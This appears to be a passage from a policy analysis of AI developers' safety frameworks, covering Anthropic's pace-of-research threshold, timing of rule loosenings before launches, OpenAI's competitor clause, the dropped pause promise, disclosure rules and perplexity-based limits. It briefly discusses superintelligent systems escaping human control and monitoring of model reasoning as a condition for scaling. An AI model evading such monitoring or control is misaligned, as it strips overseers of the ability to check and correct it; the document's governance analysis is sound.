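Anthropic had finished at least part of this before the determination. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed its goal for internal testing on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with outside testers' attempts to defeat its biological weapons filters. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, but the threshold requires completing them. In the November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and McCandlish had promised a report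 on where it stood against its policy. The clause should not allow this much delay, because a developer that expects to cross a threshold has had time to work out the implications beforehand.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also postponed initial training of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was meeting a higher standard of safety and that no incident had prompted the delay. Whatever the reason for this delay, a delay is a fitting response to a limit on pace. If progress is twice as fast as before, each week of delay postpones about two weeks of progress at the earlier rate, though research on existing models can continue.

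### A limit on pace instead of a limit on a model

A threshold for a developer's overall pace of research can catch a danger that no single model presents. Suppose a company uses four AI systems in its research, one each for writing code, designing experiments, checking results and managing computers, and each makes progress 1.2 times as fast. If their effects multiply, the company moves about 2.1 times as fast, which exceeds a threshold of two even though each system would fall far below it if tested alone.

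Applying the threshold to models used internally also removes a way of avoiding it. The early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. thezvi thought it plausible that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to keep it under the threshold. He had no direct evidence, and developers often change a model before release for ordinary reasons. But if the threshold applied only to released models, a developer would have an incentive to weaken a model before release while its own staff kept using the stronger version, and the company's pace depends on the models its staff use.

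Knowing the pace also helps a developer maintain its other thresholds. If the pace doubles, the developer should test twice as often or widen its safety margins.

A threshold based on the company's pace of research leaves the developer without a clear target for its safeguards. If a model crosses a cyberattack threshold, staff can train it to refuse requests, filter its output or withhold it. But there may be no particular model to withhold when the company's pace crosses a threshold, and restricting one of the four research systems would only reduce the pace to about 1.7. Most of Anthropic's planned measures therefore apply to the whole company. They may make fast research safer, but they don't necessarily slow it down.

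Pace is also harder to measure than ability. Staff can test a finished model in days, but they need a series of models to detect a change in the trend. Suppose an index that normally rises one point a month starts rising two, and any score may be off by three points. After three months, the new trend is only three points above the old one, a gap that measurement error could explain. By then the developer has made six months' worth of ordinary progress. People can still disagree later about what happened. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic said a lasting change in the rate of progress now fitted its scores better than the one-time jump it had reported earlier.

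The pace can also fall again while the models remain just as capable. If a chip shortage cut the factor from 2.1 to 1.6, Anthropic would be back below the threshold while still using the same powerful systems internally. Relaxing its security or monitoring for that reason would be unwise. A developer that limits pace should therefore keep its safeguards until it can show that the systems no longer need them, and should set a separate limit on what any one model can do. Anthropic partly does this by also setting a threshold for a model that could replace its whole research staff, which it says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing.

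Anthropic's policy has no level between doubling the pace of research and fully replacing the people who do it. A company whose research moved three or four times as fast as its baseline would be in a very different position from one that had just reached two, but the policy would treat them the same unless a model could also do everyone's job. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Anthropic has good reason to define the next level now, while it is still deciding what the present one requires.

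## Who approves a change, and how to tell correction from loosening

A developer is most tempted to move a threshold when the threshold is about to delay a product. By then the developer has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may launch first. But the developer also learns the most about the threshold's faults at this point, because it has just run its hardest tests on a model close to the threshold.

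A reset just before a launch is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose that, of 100 resets, 50 correct a real fault and 50 merely loosen a rule. If 30 of the corrections and 45 of the loosenings come just before a launch, then 45 of those 75 resets are loosenings, so knowing the timing raises the chance of a loosening only from 50% to 60%.

The same temptation can affect a developer's decisions even when the developer doesn't change the wording. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. This incentive grows as the requirements attached to a threshold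 become stricter.

### Five questions about a reset

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can ask:

1. Was a release pending?
2. Is the evidence for the change public?
3. Would the old rule have blocked something the developer wanted to do?
4. Who approved the change?
5. Did the developer tighten anything in exchange?

The most revealing question is usually whether the old rule would have blocked anything. If not, the developer gained little by loosening it. To find out, someone has to apply the old and new rules to the same models, much as JPMorgan reran its discarded risk model and got almost twice the reported figure. The answer can change over time, because a rule that blocks nothing today might block next year's model.

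Public evidence matters because a developer with a legitimate reason for a reset should have evidence to show, such as a dangerous model that the old wording missed. If some of that evidence is too dangerous to publish, an independent reviewer can read it and report whether it supports the change.

Approval is a meaningful check only if the person giving it could refuse and would not suffer from a delay. When a developer loosens one safeguard, tightening another offsets the change best if it reduces the same danger. For example, more frequent reports on a model's biology skills do not compensate for weaker protection against theft of its weights.

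Loosening a rule can still be right, since the rule may be stricter than the danger warrants. A developer that thinks so should say that it is loosening the rule and justify the change.

### A narrower security standard, eight days before a launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about insiders, people within the company who might steal a model's weights. Its AI Safety Level 3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to protect against. The new footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. It released Claude Opus 4 eight days later and put its Level 3 safeguards into effect that month.

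Before the amendment, the exclusion covered only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Afterward, it covered insiders who met either condition. A skilled engineer who planned to sell the weights to a competitor was now out of scope, and so was an unskilled employee blackmailed by a foreign government.

There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, and no company can easily stop a clever person who already has legitimate access. In October 2024, Anthropic also described many planned protections against insiders, including temporary permissions to access the weights, approval by more than one person, fake weights to trap thieves, and simulated insider attacks. Those plans were not binding, but they suggest the company did not intend to ignore insiders.

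The timing is harder to defend. If Anthropic already met the old standard, it could have launched Opus 4 and narrowed the standard later; otherwise, the old rule would have required it to improve its security first. Anthropic describes the amendment on its policy page but doesn't say whether it met the old standard, or list anything it tightened in exchange. It did publish a redline, a copy with the changes marked, so readers could at least check how the wording changed.

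On this evidence, the amendment looks more like a loosening than a correction. How much it mattered depends on how many people could have reached the weights. Anthropic could instead have kept the standard, declared a temporary exception for insiders it could not yet stop, and set a date for meeting the standard in full. Banks do roughly this when a limit is breached. They record the breach and who approved it, and the old limit still applies to the next case.

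### OpenAI and the careless competitor

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, a day before it released o3 and o4-mini. Under the new version, OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion and could relax its safeguards if a competitor behaved recklessly.

Persuasion was probably not blocking the release of any OpenAI model when the company removed it from its framework. The first version of the framework allowed OpenAI to release only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards, and OpenAI had rated several earlier models Medium for persuasion. But a model rated one level higher could not have been released, so the change removed an obstacle that OpenAI might soon have met.

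OpenAI said publicly that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm, and that it planned to deal with the danger through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying. However, it had written those criteria for the same document. Later that year, Google DeepMind added a critical threshold for harmful manipulation, so another leading developer evidently thought a similar threshold was workable. In exchange, OpenAI introduced reports on its safeguards and took misalignment inside the company more seriously.

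The **competitor clause** applies if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm;
- remains more protective than the other developer.

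The clause makes sense if the competitor's model has no safeguards. In the numerical example, an unprotected model adds 0.3 successful biological attacks a year, and the developer accepts an increase of only 0.001. If a competitor gives everyone an equally capable model without safeguards, that increase of 0.3 will happen anyway, and the developer's safeguards will prevent almost no attacks.

Lowering safeguards in response to a competitor makes much less sense if the competitor's model has some protection. Suppose the competitor's safeguards stop 90% of the added attacks, so 0.03 a year succeed. The developer lowers its own safeguards from 99.7% to 91%, which is still better than the competitor's. Attackers who fail with one model then try the other. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, about 0.054 attacks a year now succeed. The developer has added 0.024, which is 24 times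 the increase it accepts. If it had kept its original safeguards, it would have added about 0.0008.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out that second case, but the company has not said how large an increase would be "meaningful". The condition about staying ahead of the competitor does not set a minimum either. If the competitor drops to 80%, OpenAI could drop to 81%. Two companies with this clause could not start such a decline between themselves, because neither could move first, but a careless company without the clause could cause both to lower their safeguards.

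Anthropic also had a competitor clause. According to Williams and Freund, its original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version had a much weaker condition, that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers still believed that the company's promises were unconditional.

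### The promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if it could not provide them. The policy's third version, in February 2026, removed the commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

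Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considered the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

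The change did not coincide with an obvious launch. Claude Opus 4.6 had already been assessed, and Anthropic said it was acting before reaching the higher levels. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, but its policy page lists no redline for version 3.0. It does list one for version 2.2 and for each of the three versions after 3.0. Readers most need a redline when almost everything has changed, though a complete rewrite is hard to mark up.

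Anthropic's old policy required security against theft by state-level attackers for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 kept the threshold, defined as two years of progress in one, but moved the security standard to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Nine months later, in November, Anthropic determined that it had met the current version of the threshold. Under the old rule, the company would probably have had to reach that security standard or pause. This might have happened somewhat later, because the old threshold concerned what a model could already do, while Anthropic based its determination on the progress it expected.

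Anthropic offered several things in return, including regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and outside review in some circumstances. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective ones, if it could do so at a similar cost.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and they doubted that a report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect while the company kept selling the model. They also worried that other developers would copy the weaker promise without the reports and the roadmap.

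They came to a more favourable view by considering what else Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have left it behind. It could have kept the promise but used its competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honest limits were better than commitments a company won't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

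Williams and Freund are right that a false promise can be worse than none, because governments may delay making laws if they believe a company will restrain itself. But Anthropic could have made a smaller promise and kept it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Neither had to give up its place among the leading companies. In February, Anthropic could have promised to pause for a fixed period, such as six weeks, whenever it could not show that a risk was acceptable, and to let outside reviewers examine the case during that time. Williams and Freund also suggested less demanding commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and requiring directors to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability.

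In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Outsiders learn very little from this, because every company is free to pause. Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw no explanation of why Amodei believed the company would notice in time.

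The rewrite also changed what happens when nobody knows how careful the competitors are. Anthropic's old policy started with strict future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts with lighter safeguards, and Anthropic adopts stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies give much the same result when everyone can see what competitors are doing. When they can't, the safeguards stay where they started, which means they are lighter under the new policy. OpenAI has complained that it doesn't know how careful its competitors are, so the starting point matters a good deal.

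Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the dropped commitment among nine complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself without a rule, but they don't help outsiders predict when it will do so again, which was the purpose of the rule.

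### Who can refuse, and who finds out

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the company's leadership decides, while a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to a bank's, where directors must approve the risk appetite themselves.

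Anthropic has since strengthened the Trust. Under version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, can approve the reviewers and is entitled to regular briefings. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its models add little to the risk that other companies already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This extra check is sensible because the argument is convenient for the company and hard for anyone else to test.

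These powers concern reports on models, however. A rewritten threshold can change the conclusion of every later report, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as any single report.

Version 3.0 required outside review only if a model was "highly capable", meaning it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. The reviewers would judge whether the redactions materially changed the report's conclusions. A third party also checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but a company that weakens a rule and follows the weaker version will still pass this check.

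The ways of finding out about a reset differ mainly in their timing.

| Check | When it happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the board | Before the change | Directors who also want the product to launch |
| Changelog and redline | When the change takes effect | The reasons, if the company gives only the wording |
| California's publication rule | Up to 30 days after the change | A launch in the meantime |
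| Notice to the EU's AI Office | Within five business days of the decision | Public criticism, since only the regulator has to see it |
| Yearly outside review | Up to a year after the change | A weak rule that the company obeys |

California requires a large developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither this rule nor the EU's code of practice applied when Anthropic made its amendment in May 2025, but the dates show how they could have affected disclosure. Under California's rule, a company that narrowed a standard on 14 May and launched a model on 22 May could wait until 13 June, 22 days after the launch, to publish the change and its justification. Under the EU code, the AI Office would have had the new text by 21 May, the day before the launch. Anthropic's practice of publishing redlines was faster than either.

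Illinois will add audits from 2028. An audit could reveal a loosening if the auditor compared the new rules with the old ones and tested both on the same models. If the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its current rules, the audit would have the same weakness as the yearly review.

A company can also have one document for legal compliance and another that it says it follows. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin called the compliance document weaker and said it had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would, if necessary, submit one document for the law and another "for real". If the 30-day rule covers only the compliance document, a company could loosen the more demanding one without a legal duty to justify the change.

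Two of Anthropic's practices are worth copying. Its August risk report has a section listing policy changes since the previous report, including the new thresholds and redaction rules, so readers can see what has changed before reading the results. Anthropic also keeps an archive of roadmap goals it has completed or meaningfully altered, with their original wording and target dates. The entry for internal testing of safeguards records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of success. An archive of old thresholds, showing which models would have crossed each one, would be even more useful.

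A developer could remove much of the suspicion by tightening rules immediately but publishing any loosening 30 days before it takes effect. Someone with no stake in the launch would also have to approve the loosening. A real correction would usually still be justified after the wait. If the old rule was about to block a product, the wait would delay the launch, but it would also give outsiders time to object before the product went on sale.

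### OpenAI's adjustable limits

A company with better approval rules still faces pressure from its competitors. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits that would apply to all leading developers. Infocom, a Greek technology site, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's proposal appeared a few hours after Anthropic's.

OpenAI wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its leaders argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people could understand, and that society should decide where to set the limit. The limits would be adjustable, and developers could raise them as people gained confidence in methods of safety, security and alignment, and as human abilities developed.

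A limit of this kind is designed to be reset, so the same five questions will arise each time. Sharing the limit among companies would help with one of them, because a company would no longer fall behind its competitors by waiting. But if the companies alone decided when to change the limit, they would all want to raise it once each had a model ready that exceeded it. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

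OpenAI favours basing the limits partly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in small pieces called tokens. If p is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to encourage others to do the same. The percentages below assume natural logarithms, and the average is geometric.

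| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that large new abilities have appeared as perplexity improved, even though nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which point. Perplexity has also remained informative for years, while tests of particular skills soon become too easy. He suggests that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they have reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning. One attraction is that a developer could apply such a limit before anyone knew what the next model could do.

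He also lists four weaknesses. The first is that the figures are hard to compare between companies, which use different data. Even on identical text, the figures depend on how a model splits it into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with −ln(p) values adding up to 800 for each. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,250, its log-perplexity is 0.64. A limit that stops models below 0.70 would stop only the second, although both are equally good. Measuring per character would solve the token problem, but the companies would still have to agree on the text. Infocom points out that outsiders cannot check the internal code that produces OpenAI's figures.

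Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, so a limit based on it can't show whether a model poses a biological danger, a digital one or none. No one knows the lowest possible figure either, since some text is impossible to predict, so the same drop could represent very different amounts of progress. If the floor were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same move would remove only 22%.

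The most serious weakness of perplexity as a safety limit is that it reflects only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without improving its perplexity. Much of the danger in 2026 came from training after pretraining, which taught models to use tools and work for days on their own. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model far more dangerous.

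Developers now want their reported perplexity to be as low as possible. If there were a limit, a developer near it would want the figure to look higher, and could raise it by testing on unfamiliar text. Outsiders would need to run the test themselves on text the developer had not chosen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quoted a METR employee who was unsure it was the right measure for controlling the pace of AI but thought it much better than computing power alone, because more efficient methods now account for much of the acceleration. Pachocki also proposes combining perplexity with other measurements. It would work best as an early alarm that prompts a developer to run fuller tests, and would work poorly as the only condition for continuing.

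### Amodei's legislative principles

Amodei wants the law to set the limits. His proposal has five principles, which the Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in some detail:

- Developers must assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
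- A government agency or licensed third party tests and audits models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait.
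- The authorities can block a model that has reached a certain level of ability if its safeguards do not match that level.

The last principle is a capability threshold controlled by a regulator instead of the company. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing it would have to persuade the regulator rather than rewrite its own policy. This addresses the incentive problem more directly than any changelog. It also partly answers Williams and Freund, who complained in the spring that Anthropic blamed its retreat on a lack of collective action but did too little to promote stronger laws.

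Regulators, too, can loosen thresholds, as the OCC has proposed to do for American banks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Under such a law, if a federal regulator set a threshold too high, a state could still set a lower one, and a court could still hold a developer responsible.

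The company's earlier draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, gives some reason for caution. Calvin said that it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei takes a stronger position on state law in his essay, but the essay is an outline, and how strict a law is will depend on how the bill defines terms such as "unacceptable".

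Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It is testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research to make the next one more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work once it has judged the model safe to use internally. Amodei describes this as a first step. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants the law to require, so Anthropic has not yet adopted on its own the delay it would accept if other developers had to wait too. This is consistent with its argument about competitors and suggests how much longer it might wait under a shared rule.

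Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks that authoritarian states might build such systems first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

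Mowshowitz supports much of the proposal but doubts that its first three principles would have much force. He does not see how to write a rule for risk reports that a determined company could not game, and he notes that the leading developers already test their models before release. He also thinks the companies have given the evaluators now working inside them less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see the results behind a threshold cannot judge whether a change to it was a correction. A law based on these principles would therefore need to give evaluators a right to see the evidence for a reset and let the regulator keep the old threshold in force until the evaluators had seen it.
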